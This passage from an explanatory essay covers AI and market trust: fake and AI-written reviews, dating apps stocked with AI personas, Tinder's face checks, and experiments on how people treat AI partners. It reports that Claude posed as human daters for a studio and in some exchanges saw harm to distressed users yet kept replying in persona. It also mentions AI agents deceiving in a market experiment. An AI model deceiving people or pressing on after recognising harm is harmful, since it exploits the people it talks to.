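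Gandhi and colleagues then simulated the market with and without fakes. Fake reviews cost shoppers about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. The typical seller that bought reviews could charge $0.23 more, while the typical honest seller charged $0.06 less. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in a 2025 version of the study, fake reviews raised unit sales by 27.2% for sellers that bought them and lowered honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%.

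Most of the harm to shoppers came from believing fake reviews. In the 2024 version, distrust on its own left shoppers slightly better off, because sellers who couldn't stand out through their ratings had to compete on price. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) summarises the 2025 version, which finds that price competition offsets most, but not all, of the harm from distrust. Honest sellers pay for this through lower prices.

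Buyers do discount good products because of bad ones, which is the first step in Akerlof's process, but a discount of six cents is unlikely to drive many sellers out. The simulations recalculate prices but don't model sellers entering or leaving, so some honest sellers may still have left. They also cover only reviews that sellers bought from people on Facebook, and large numbers of AI-written reviews could lower trust further.

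### Making false reviews expensive

Meng and colleagues conclude that any review system without trustworthy purchase verification is now open to automated fraud. Verification makes false reviews expensive, though the Facebook groups showed that it does not keep them out. A thousand verified reviews of the $25 product with the lower production cost would cost its seller about $19,400, whereas AI could write a thousand unverified ones for very little. Verification gives the least protection for cheap products, and it depends on platforms detecting refunds made elsewhere. Amazon told shoppers in 2023 that its AI-written review summaries used only reviews from verified purchases, but those would include bought reviews it had not yet deleted.

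Platforms may not want to remove every fake review. In the 2024 simulations, Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews. It would lose more if it did so without telling anyone, because shoppers would stay distrustful while the extra sales from fake reviews disappeared. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but still finds that platforms have limited incentives to police them.

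Governments have therefore added penalties. In October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned the buying and selling of fake reviews, with fines of up to almost $52,000 per violation. If a fake review of the worse $25 product brings in ten extra sales, the seller makes $80 on those sales and spends $19.40 on the review, for a gain of about $61. A one-in-850 chance of the maximum fine would cancel that gain on average.

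Sellers are hard to find, and fines are hard to collect from them. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those sellers were in mainland China. A small firm there may reasonably doubt that the FTC will ever fine it.

In September 2024 the FTC also sued the maker of Rytr, an AI writing tool. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, the FTC said that some subscribers had used Rytr to write hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for businesses such as garage door repairers and sellers of "replica" handbags. Suing a toolmaker is easier than tracing its customers, but any general-purpose chatbot can write the same reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

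A 2023 UK government study, cited by Meng and colleagues, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was fake. The government announced a ban on fake reviews in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. The ban also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, so regulators can act against the sites, which can't easily disappear. The Trustpilot data end in December 2024, two months after the US rule took effect and before the UK ban did, so it is too early to judge either law from them.

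Another approach is to have sellers put down a deposit, which they lose if their claim turns out to be false. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested these "staked claims" in an experimental online market with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales. AI agents did deceive in this market, and staking limited the deception.

This resembles Grossman's guarantees, except that a seller who disappears still loses the deposit. The deposit has to be large when lies are hard to catch. If a false claim earns a seller $8 per sale and one lie in four is caught, the deposit must exceed $32 per sale to make lying unprofitable, which is more than the price of the headphones. An honest seller eventually gets the money back, but a new seller may not be able to tie up that much.

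Someone also has to decide whether a claim was true. The organisers of an experiment can set each product's quality and check claims against it, but a shopping site would probably have to rely on complaints from buyers. AI can write those too, so a seller could use false complaints to make an honest competitor lose its deposit. Requiring proof of purchase with each complaint would at least make each false one cost as much as the product.

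## Dating apps with AI personas, and the face checks meant to remove them

A shopper loses nothing when an AI-written review leads them to a good vacuum cleaner, but a dater who has been writing to an AI persona has lost all the time they spent on it.

The options for dealing with AI personas on a dating app depend on who runs it. A studio in China filled its own dating apps with them. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, has been trying to keep them out by asking users to show their faces live.

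### Apps that supplied the fakes

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the studio's case, labelled GTG-15001. The studio built more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the US and advertised the apps as fully human. Most profiles were AI personas running on Anthropic's model, Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people.

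Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or up to 94 per person. That is nearly seven a day for each person, so many of them must have thought they were getting to know someone.

The feed held roughly three personas to every real person. The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude could not, such as appear live on camera. For their messages, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

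According to Anthropic, the feed consisted entirely of AI personas and paid workers. If so, customers had no chance of meeting one another, and every profile was a lemon, including those of the workers, who would have passed any proof of personhood but were there to earn money.

The studio made its money from a quota on matching and messaging. Customers bought refills with in-app coins, so each reply from a persona gave them a reason to spend more. Two real people who get on will soon swap phone numbers and stop paying to write to each other, but a persona never moves the conversation off the app, and it can keep many conversations going at once. The apps also invented likes and profile visitors when no real ones were available.

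In the usual romance scam, a fraudster builds trust and then asks for a large sum. Losses to those scams rose by 38% in 2025, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The studio didn't need to ask for a large sum, because it could collect small payments for as long as the conversation lasted. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's earnings.

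### Why the studio's own checks could not have helped

On the job board described earlier, the site was separate from the hidden agents' principals, so it could have gained by removing the agents. Here one firm ran the marketplace and also supplied the AI personas. It could have required a face scan from every customer and exempted its own profiles. A "verified" badge would only have made those profiles more convincing.

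The video calls worked much the same way. A live call is a good signal in Spence's sense because a real person can make one more easily than a persona can. The studio sent the signal by hiring real people to make the calls. A customer who had seen one match on camera would trust the app and its other profiles more.

That trust would often be misplaced. Suppose every gig worker agrees to a call, so a request succeeds with one profile in four. On an honest app, perhaps one person in four would also agree to a call with a stranger, so getting a call wouldn't help a customer tell which kind of app they are using. Insisting on a call with every match would have screened out most of the personas, but the customer would still have been talking to someone paid per call.

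Reputation, another usual remedy, works poorly against a studio with more than 20 brands. If customers give up on one app, the studio still has the others and can release the next one under a new name.

Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. But Claude had already supplied the messages, and it had stayed in character in nearly every exchange the investigators sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play companion, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the sampled exchanges, some with people who disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but replied in persona anyway. The studio also used models from other providers, so it may have moved its work to them after the ban.

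### The precedent of Ashley Madison

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, ran a cruder version of this business before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2016, a year after hackers published the site's records, the FTC alleged that its operators had used fake profiles of women until August 2014 to turn men into paying members. Men had to pay before they could send messages, so a message from a fake profile gave them a reason to pay.

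The journalist Annalee Newitz, who examined the leaked code for Gizmodo, counted about 70,000 female bots and a few dozen male ones. The bots sent short stock openers, which were enough to sell a first message but couldn't sustain a conversation for two weeks. Claude's personas could keep a conversation going that long, so the studio could charge for all of it.

Ashley Madison had lured 19 million Americans, according to the FTC. Its owners paid about $1.6 million, or about 8 cents per person, to settle with the FTC and several states, and the settlement also covered the site's poor security. The site survived both the leak and the penalty. Exposure doesn't necessarily drive customers out of a market, even when they learn that the marketplace itself supplied the fakes.

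### What Tinder and Hinge measured

Match Group's Face Check is a liveness check, which tests whether a live face is in front of the camera. The user records a short video selfie, and the software compares it with their profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. People who pass get a "Photo Verified" badge. At the time of the first results, Tinder required the check for new users in California and seven countries, according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Sees 60% Drop in Bad Actors After Face ID Launch*.

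The face check works mainly by making accounts harder to create in bulk. AI can produce a thousand personas for very little money, but each account now needs a live face that matches its photos and isn't already used by another account.

The company has published several figures for the effect, and they count different things.

| App | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder, first results | Exposure to potentially deceptive profiles | Over 60% |
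| Tinder, first results | User reports about such accounts | Over 40% |
| Tinder, later | Interactions with bad actors | Over 50% |
| Hinge, early 2026 | Interactions with bad actors | 20–30% |

"Exposure" measures how often users come across bad accounts, not how many exist. If the app began ranking suspicious profiles lower in the feed, exposure would fall even if all of them stayed on the app. "Interactions" in the Hinge figure refers to profile views rather than conversations, and the figure comes from a weighted random sample of those views, according to a footnote to Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026).

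"Bad actors" also include spammers and attempted scammers as well as automated fake profiles, so none of these figures is a count of AI personas. The figures also depend on a person or system judging which of the sampled accounts are bad. A persona good enough to pass as a person would be counted as genuine both before and after the check, just as a good survey agent might escape the panels' detectors.

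If exposure to bad accounts fell to about 40% of its old level and reports fell to about 60%, as Tinder's first two figures indicate, each remaining encounter with a bad account was about one and a half times as likely to produce a report. Perhaps the accounts that survived were more often run by real people, who can pass a face check and can do more harm than a bot that nobody answers.

A similar difference might explain why Hinge's result was so much smaller, since Hinge may have had fewer crude fakes to remove. A check that stopped four in five accounts with false faces, and nobody else, would cut exposure by 60% on an app where three quarters of the bad actors had false faces, but by only 25% on an app where about three in ten did.

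Match Group has not published a control group for any of these results, so we can't separate the effect of Face Check from that of other changes, such as Tinder's reworking of its recommendations in the same period. The company could produce a fairly good comparison, because Tinder introduced the check in the UK and Singapore well after California. Users in those two countries could have served as the control group for the early launches.

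The figures also leave out how common bad accounts were to begin with. A 60% drop could be a fall from 5% of the profiles people see to 2%, or from 0.5% to 0.2%. Someone who looks at 200 profiles a week would see four bad ones instead of ten in the first case, and two every five weeks instead of one a week in the second. Only the first drop would be likely to affect whether people stay on the app.

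A large effect is still plausible. Face Check targets the fakes that are easiest to make, those with stolen or invented photos, and such accounts are unlikely to get through in the same numbers as before.

### What the check cost

Match Group's *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* (2026) calls Face Check's effect on Hinge's revenue "minimal". For Tinder, the company reports one figure for all its tests of changes to the user experience, without giving Face Check's share. Those tests reduced Tinder's revenue by $6 million in the last quarter of 2025. Match Group told investors that this reduction was $8 million smaller than it had expected. The tests cost about $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the company allowed for $10 million in the second.

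Tinder took in $455 million from its users in that first quarter, so the tests cost it about 1% of revenue. Face Check cost no more than that, unless gains from some tests offset losses from others. This is cheap for a measure that may have cut users' contact with bad accounts by more than half.

Match Group seems to have better incentives than Amazon, which lost a little revenue in one simulation by removing fake reviews. A dating app that sells subscriptions has some reason to keep its users single, but little reason to let outsiders' bots annoy them. The Chinese studio earned money from each extra message, whereas bots on Tinder mostly earn money for somebody other than Tinder.

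### A real face with someone else's words

A face check shows that a live person resembles the photos on the account, but not who writes the messages afterwards. The gig workers on the Chinese apps could have passed one easily, and a scammer on Tinder could pay someone to record a selfie and then leave the account to an AI. That costs more than using a stolen photo, but it would be worth paying if one victim might send thousands of dollars. The check also doesn't show that the person is single, or honest about anything else. Tinder's World ID badge, a separate proof of personhood, has the same limits.

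Many of the people who pass the face check as themselves let AI write for them, though they do turn up for the date. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the most common use of AI in dating is to draft messages to potential matches and interpret their replies.

Whether daters who use AI to help with their messages are lemons depends on what the messages were supposed to show. Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, is comfortable starting conversations in person but finds it hard on apps, so she asks ChatGPT and Claude for help. Without AI, her messages would make her seem worse company than she is. Someone who is dull in person and witty only with ChatGPT's help is using the same tool to hide a real defect. The person reading the messages can't tell which kind of dater sent them.

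An opening message that mentioned something in the profile used to suggest that the sender had read it, a little like a proposal on Freelancer.com. AI can now write such a message for every profile in the feed. If daters respond as employers did, they will give less credit to thoughtful openers, which will hurt people who write their own. Unlike employers, though, daters can learn a lot in one evening by going on a first date, so the harm should mostly be disappointing dates.

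Daters disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student, told the Associated Press that he could see the benefit of AI for icebreakers but would consider continued use a "small red flag." Clara Sullivan, 22, would not reply to someone if she knew that AI was writing their messages. Dani Cohen, 27, would rather get an AI-written farewell than hear nothing. Sullivan can apply her rule only if she finds out about the AI, and the rule gives people who use it a reason not to tell her.

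A handful of interviews can't show how common these views are. ABC News also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. But that question was about relationships in general, so it doesn't measure how many people would turn down a date over a message.

One man told CBS News (*In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI*, 2026) that the AI enhancement of his dating photos was "very subtle". A face check has to allow for haircuts, make-up and bad lighting, so it will presumably also accept subtly enhanced photos.

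Hinge offers AI-powered conversation starters, much as Freelancer.com offered a proposal writer. It has also begun testing a badge called Signals for users who complete their profile, answer messages and have meaningful conversations. Match Group reports better dating outcomes in early results. The badge would have been a sensible way to reward effort before chatbots, which can now do all three things for anyone.

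Two of Hinge's other features look harder to fake. Friend's Take lets a dater's friends add short comments to the profile, which work like references if the friends are real. Date Ideas lets users propose a time and place to meet at the outset. A proposal such as bowling on Thursday is a test that no AI persona can pass, because it can't show up, and it adds no burden for honest daters, who are hoping to meet someone anyway.

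### Are bots the reason people are leaving?

Tinder has been losing users for years. Its monthly users fell 10% in the year to March 2025 and another 7% in the year to March 2026, about 16% in total. Adverse selection might explain the decline if bots waste people's time and those with the best chances of meeting someone elsewhere leave first.

If bots were the main cause, we would expect other apps with bots to shrink too, but Match Group's brands did not move together in the first quarter of 2026.

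| Apps | Paying users | Change in a year | Change in revenue per paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | 8.6 million | −5% | +7% |
| Hinge | 2.0 million | +15% | +11% |
| Match, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and smaller brands | 2.0 million | −16% | +11% |
| Pairs and Azar | 0.9 million | −9% | +2% |

Hinge had enough bad actors that a 20–30% cut was worth announcing, yet it still grew quickly. Part of that growth came from opening in new countries, and Hinge may always have had fewer bots than Tinder. But its success shows that people haven't lost faith in dating apps altogether. Azar had a separate problem because Apple removed it from the App Store for six weeks.

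Spending doesn't fit Akerlof's account well either. Buyers in his market offer less as their confidence falls, whereas Tinder's remaining customers paid about 2% more on average, after adjusting for exchange rates. This is weak evidence, since those who quit may have been the ones who spent least.

Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, told investors on an earnings call that Tinder had "grown stale" because it had innovated too little and concentrated on making money quickly (Match Group, 2025). New managers often blame their predecessors, but his account does explain why Tinder shrank while Hinge grew.

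The period after Face Check is harder to interpret. Match Group's *Tinder Y/Y DAU and MAU Trends Improve as Turnaround Gains Momentum* (2026) reported that Tinder's daily users were down 4% year over year in the second quarter of 2026, the smallest fall in ten quarters. Rascoff credited a combination of new recommendation algorithms, stronger safety measures, new features and a rebrand. Paying users across the group still fell by 6%, to 13.3 million, and FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reported another fall in the third quarter.

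Some of the fall in users may come from removing bots. Match Group defines a monthly user as a registered user who has visited the app that month, and a bot that logs in seems to meet that definition. If 3% of Tinder's accounts were bots and Face Check removed half of them, the total would drop by 1.5% even if no people left. The number of paying users is a better guide to whether people are leaving, because most bots have little reason to subscribe.

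Tinder's preferred measure has the opposite weakness. It tracks "Sparks", or sustained back-and-forth conversations, as a proxy for real connection. In March 2026 the share of users who had one was up 6% on the year before. But a good AI persona is very good at sustaining conversations, so the Chinese studio's apps would have scored very well on this measure.

The most useful evidence on adverse selection would show who stays. Match Group reports that the share of Tinder's users still active after 30 days rose by 1% in the year to March, and by 3% among young women in the US, a group it considers critical to the app. If women get more unwanted messages than men and have more alternatives, they should be among the first to leave a bad pool and to benefit from a cleaner one. The figures are consistent with that, but the new recommendation system could explain them equally well, since the company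 says it produced particularly strong gains for women.

Bots are probably one of several causes, and the Hinge comparison suggests they are not the largest. People who have already left also can't see that the feed is cleaner. Tinder is trying to win some of them back with local in-person events, which would rule out AI personas. In the Los Angeles pilot, 71% of eligible active users aged 18 to 24 used the app's events tab, though Match Group doesn't say how many went to an event.

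## Experiments on trust when the other party may be an AI

Match Group can't tell how many people left Tinder because of bots, since the app was changing in other ways at the same time. In a laboratory game, researchers decide who or what the counterparty is and what each player knows about it. They can therefore test Akerlof's assumption that buyers offer less when they may be facing a lemon. The clients on the job board described earlier did so automatically, but real people may not.

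### Five games with ChatGPT

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

In the Trust Game, a sender with 5 points can hand over 2, which the experimenters triple to 6, and the receiver chooses how much to give back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 5 points each and two who defect get 3 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 8 and leaves the other with 1. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earns 8 each and defecting against a cooperator earns only 5, so cooperating is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. In the Coordination Game, each player names one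 of five planets, and both earn more if they match. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers the other a share of 10 points, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything.

In each game, ChatGPT could act as an agent for one player, who kept the winnings. In one version, a random draw gave ChatGPT the decision half the time. In another, the player chose whether to delegate. In both versions, the other player made two decisions, one in case they faced a person and one in case they faced ChatGPT. In a third version, the player could delegate secretly, so the other player made a single decision without knowing which they faced.

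The table combines the two versions in which players knew.

| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game: sent the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust Game: points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination Game: named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum Game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
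| Ultimatum Game: smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Dvorak and colleagues put these decisions on a common scale and averaged them. When ChatGPT took over at random, the average was 0.69 with a human partner and 0.65 with ChatGPT. When the other player had chosen to delegate, the averages were further apart, at 0.71 and 0.63. Letting players tailor ChatGPT to their own personality made no difference to how others treated it.

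The drop is consistent but moderate, and the design may exaggerate it. Asking someone for one decision about a person and another about ChatGPT encourages them to answer differently.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated that if both players acted as people did towards AI, their expected earnings would fall by about 6%. The published version also counts ChatGPT's choices, which were often generous. With these included, AI raised average earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Ultimatum Game, even though people treated it worse.

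### When players were unsure

Players who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they faced a person. They averaged 0.71 on the same scale, compared with 0.69 for players who knew their partner was human, even though they knew the other player could delegate to ChatGPT and, on average, thought it likely that others would.

Players in this version delegated 41% of their decisions. Someone who discounted for that as Akerlof's buyers do would have arrived at about 0.67, which is 59% of the way from the ChatGPT figure to the human one. The difference between 0.67 and 0.71 is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because nearly 1,000 people took part in the comparison.

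People delegated 38% of decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would know, and 3 percentage points more when the other player would not. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people expected a worse response if they used AI openly. Players who delegated also didn't have to write a short justification, so both figures probably overstate how much people wanted ChatGPT to decide for them.

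If people don't discount for the chance that the other party is an AI, the market doesn't unravel, at least at first, but whoever meets a bad agent bears the loss, like the unsuspecting clients on the job board. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a person who cooperated 56% of the time would earn 6.3 points on average against ChatGPT, which always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, the same person would earn 1.9 points and the agent would earn 5.8.

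The Trust Game is closer to a market, because the sender resembles a buyer who pays in advance. Sending 2 points to a person brought back 2.55 on average. If agents that returned nothing secretly replaced 22% of receivers, the average return would fall to 2 and senders would no longer gain. If the share rose further, senders who ignored the risk would keep sending and lose points on average.

Players could not learn this because Dvorak and colleagues gave no feedback between games. Feedback would often have reassured them, since ChatGPT also cooperated every time in the Stag Hunt. The exception is the Trust Game, where ChatGPT returned little and senders earned less when it was randomly chosen to decide for the receiver. People who had lost money to such agents for months might stop trusting unknown partners.

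*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a small study of romance scams. Participants trusted an AI chat partner that posed as human more than a real human partner, and more of them did what the AI asked.

### When the mere possibility of AI lowered cooperation

In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) got a different result. They compared two groups of about 80 people, none of whom were allowed to use AI. One group learned that their three teammates weren't allowed to use it either, while the other learned that some of their teammates might use it.

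In the first game, each person had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four members, so the giver lost 0.6 while the team received 1.6 in total. The possibility of AI lowered the average contribution from 9.53 tokens to 7.39, or 22%. In the second game, effort was rewarded only up to the level of the team member who did least, and average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4, or 18%. The samples were small, and neither result clears the usual threshold for statistical significance by much.

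Only the second result looks much like Akerlof's mechanism. There, people expected less effort from teammates who might use AI, so they put in less themselves. In the shared-pot game, people whose teammates might use AI expected almost the same contributions from teammates as the other group did, but still gave less. Their sense of how much others considered appropriate changed, and they felt less close to their teammates. This suggests a weaker sense of obligation rather than a fear of being cheated.

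One possible reason these results conflict with those of Dvorak and colleagues is that participants could not use a tool their teammates might have had, which may have seemed unfair. Dvorak's participants each played both with and without access to ChatGPT. Group size may also matter. If each of three teammates has a 30% chance of using AI, there is a 66% chance that at least one does, and in the second game one low contributor is enough to waste everyone else's effort.

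The suspicion had some basis. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each for advice on the shared-pot game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs, and Gemini 3 Fast did so in 43.

AI can also change how people read each other's promises. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the Trust Game in which receivers could send a message first. Some receivers could also choose a ready-made promise written by ChatGPT, and both sides knew this. Promises became more common, but senders believed the AI-written ones less. Senders also trusted receivers who chose to send nothing less than receivers who had no way to send a message. They treated silence as bad news, as in the full-disclosure result, even though a promise in this game did not prove that the receiver was trustworthy.

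The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall trust was about the same as when people wrote all the messages. The lower trust in AI-written promises was undeserved, because less trustworthy receivers were no more likely to use them. These promises came from people using AI, rather than from AI agents.

### Paying to punish AI users

Some people will give up money to reduce AI users' earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group of participants counted emojis in five picture grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some of them could press a button to see an AI's answer. A second group of 491 people then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the first group's bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and earned the spender nothing.

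On average, participants spent about 7 pence to destroy 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for all five grids. People in games like this sometimes destroy money for no clear reason, so AI use does not account for all of the 36%. But the punishment rose steadily with the number of grids the person had used AI for.

People who truthfully reported not using AI could also lose money, because others who reported the same might be lying. Participants destroyed more of someone's bonus when that person only reported not using AI than when the experiment had recorded that they hadn't. Among heavy users, however, those who reported their use lost less than those whose use the experiment had recorded.

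This is a laboratory version of the disclosure penalty, the loss of trust, sales or funding that people suffer when they declare AI use. It probably exaggerates the penalty in ordinary trade. The number of frogs in a grid was of no use to anyone, so the bonus only rewarded effort, whereas a client on Freelancer.com wants working code. Each participant also judged 13 cases side by side, which drew attention to the differences in AI use.

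### What players learn from experience

Before ChatGPT, there was good reason to think that people would never come to trust a partner they knew to be a machine. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found that a bot was better than people at getting others to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but lost this advantage when players knew it was a bot. The researchers had hoped that players would overcome their distrust as they saw how the bot behaved, but one of them, Talal Rahwan, told Scientific American that "we failed at this goal."

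Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found a more encouraging result in an experiment with 234 people. Most of them played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. Mutual cooperation earned 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while defecting against a cooperator earned 37.

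Repetition lets a player earn more by cooperating than by defecting, which is never possible in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If a partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 37 + 0.8 × 17/(1 − 0.8) = 105.

People who couldn't talk to GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though the gap was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games. People who could chat therefore didn't cooperate less with a machine than with a human. They may do so when they can't chat, but the experiment couldn't test this because nobody played a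 human partner without chatting.

GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people who chatted with it every round cooperated whatever their partner did, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Because there were so few defections, it is hard to tell whether these people would have kept cooperating after one. But if the estimate is right, people were less guarded with the AI, and a less cooperative agent could exploit that.

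Even when people can exchange messages with an AI, their cooperation can depend on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) paired 1,152 students with new partners for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with messages before each round. Some students played other people, and the rest played GPT-4 agents with one of three characters. The fair agents occasionally broke a promise, but students cooperated with them about as often as with people. Students cooperated less with selfish agents. They also cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, and many took advantage of them.

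The main results were the same when Wang and colleagues told students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". So people who are unsure what they are facing respond to bad agents once they see the results. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* also reports that cooperation falls over time with a partner who always defects. But each student in Wang's experiment met only one kind of partner, which made it easy to learn how partners behaved. In a mixed market, a bad experience with one stranger is weaker evidence about the next.

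Learning is harder still in groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and a simple program in each group for ten rounds of a shared-pot game. Telling people that the fourth player was an AI rather than a human changed their contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. Labelling the bots also made no significant difference in an earlier experiment, *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*.

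People also contributed about the same amount whether the program gave everything or nothing, even though a program that gave nothing cost each of them 37.5 tokens a round compared with one that gave all 100. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was responsible for a low one.

The table compares how people treated known AI partners and human ones.

| Experiment | AI partner | Chat | Feedback | Cooperation with the AI |
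|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT, early version | No | None | Lower |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, fair | Yes | Every round | About the same |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, selfish or always cooperative | Yes | Every round | Lower |
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 | Yes | Every round | No lower |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Simple program | No | Group totals only | About the same |

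People seem to be wary of a known AI at first, then to judge it by its conduct if they can observe it. The penalty for being a known AI is clearest where players could neither talk to the AI nor see what it did. The good result with GPT-5.2 may not be due to the newer model, since that experiment also added conversation and repeated play, and the older GPT-4 did just as well when it played fairly.

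### When half the candidates are bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the lemons argument. It reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a selector with 10 points saw messages from two candidates and could keep the points or invest them in one candidate. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. In some groups all ten candidates were people, and in others five of the ten were bots running on GPT-4o.

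The bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the people in the same groups and 12.3 for people in the all-human groups. Investing in a random candidate from a mixed group would have brought back about 15 points, so the hidden bots raised the average quality of the pool.

Selectors did not notice that the bots were more generous than the people. They expected only slightly more from bots (13.7 points) than from people (12.8), because they attributed people's disappointing returns to bots and bots' generous returns to people. They invested in about 86% of rounds, compared with 93% in the all-human groups. This is Akerlof's problem with the roles reversed, since buyers undervalued the quality of the AI agents.

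In a longer experiment of 18 rounds, selectors facing hidden bots gradually chose people less often, and some kept their points instead of investing. Those with the least accurate expectations were the most likely to keep their points. This is the closest these experiments came to buyers leaving a market, and it happened in a pool where investing had good returns. But selectors still invested in about 91% of rounds in the second half.

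Labels let selectors learn about bots and people separately. In the 10-round experiment with labels, they chose people in 53% of the first two rounds and bots in 36%. In the second half, they chose people in 39% of rounds and bots in 54%. The human candidates returned less instead of competing by returning more. This made up for being chosen less often, though in the 18-round version their earnings eventually fell.

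The candidates had no better-paid alternative, so the experiments could not show good sellers leaving. Comparing no bots with 50% bots also cannot reveal a tipping point in between. A closer test would use bots that return less than people do, vary their share, and pay candidates a fixed sum for sitting out. If people returned 12.3 points and bots returned 5, an investment of 10 points would lose points on average once bots made up more than about 32% of the pool. Akerlof's theory predicts that selectors who know the share, and can't tell the candidates apart, would stop investing at that point. The results from Dvorak and colleagues suggest that many would keep investing until they had lost enough to notice.

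## Credentials that prove an account belongs to a person

In the experiments that labelled candidates as people or bots, the researchers assigned the labels, so nobody could fake them. A real marketplace has to verify whether a person is behind an account. It also has to check whether that person runs many other accounts, because a ban does little to stop someone who can open a new one for free.

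### What free identities cost newcomers

This problem is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models an online community whose members can change their names at will. Players meet at random in each round and play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each of them 1 point. Everyone can look up the past moves made under any name.

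If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, so cooperating is in their interest. But a cheat can return as a newcomer under a new name if names are free. The group can still discourage this by treating newcomers badly. Veterans often defect against them, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway until they have a record. A cheat would have to go through this again after every change of name, which makes cheating unprofitable, but honest newcomers have to go through it too.

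If a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average, and 11% if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes.

In practice, newcomers have had to accept worse terms than traders with established reputations. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When strangers traded cards from the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to mail their card first.

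An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would also keep out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred a free identity that its holder can't replace. A trusted intermediary would give each person one name per community without revealing whose it was. People could still use disposable names, but others would distrust anyone who did, so nobody in the model uses them. Newcomers then owe no dues, because they can't be cheats returning under new names.

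### How a personhood credential works

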